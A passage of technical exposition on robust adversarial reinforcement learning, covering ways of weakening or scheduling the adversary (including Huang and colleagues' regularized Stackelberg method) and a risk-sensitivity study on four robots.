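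Losing the original guarantee may not matter if a full-strength adversary can make every possible policy fail almost immediately, because all policies then have nearly the same worst-case return and the maximin objective can't separate good ones from bad ones. This may have happened with the strongest adversaries in Zhai and colleagues' pendulum experiments. In such cases, restraining the adversary gives the protagonist a problem it can solve. *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training* (Huang and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that explicitly aims for this by regularizing the adversary to produce environments that are challenging but solvable. According to Kobayashi, the method needs extra runs with an expert policy to judge what is solvable.

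If a robust policy exists, a designer can restrain the adversary at first and return it to full strength later. The protagonist then learns the basic task against weaker disturbances, and the final stage of training still uses the original objective. The risk-sensitivity study included one such method with a hand-made schedule, and it scored below ordinary adversarial training on all four robots. But its adversary acted through the robot's own motors instead of applying outside forces, so the result doesn't show whether the schedule caused the lower scores.
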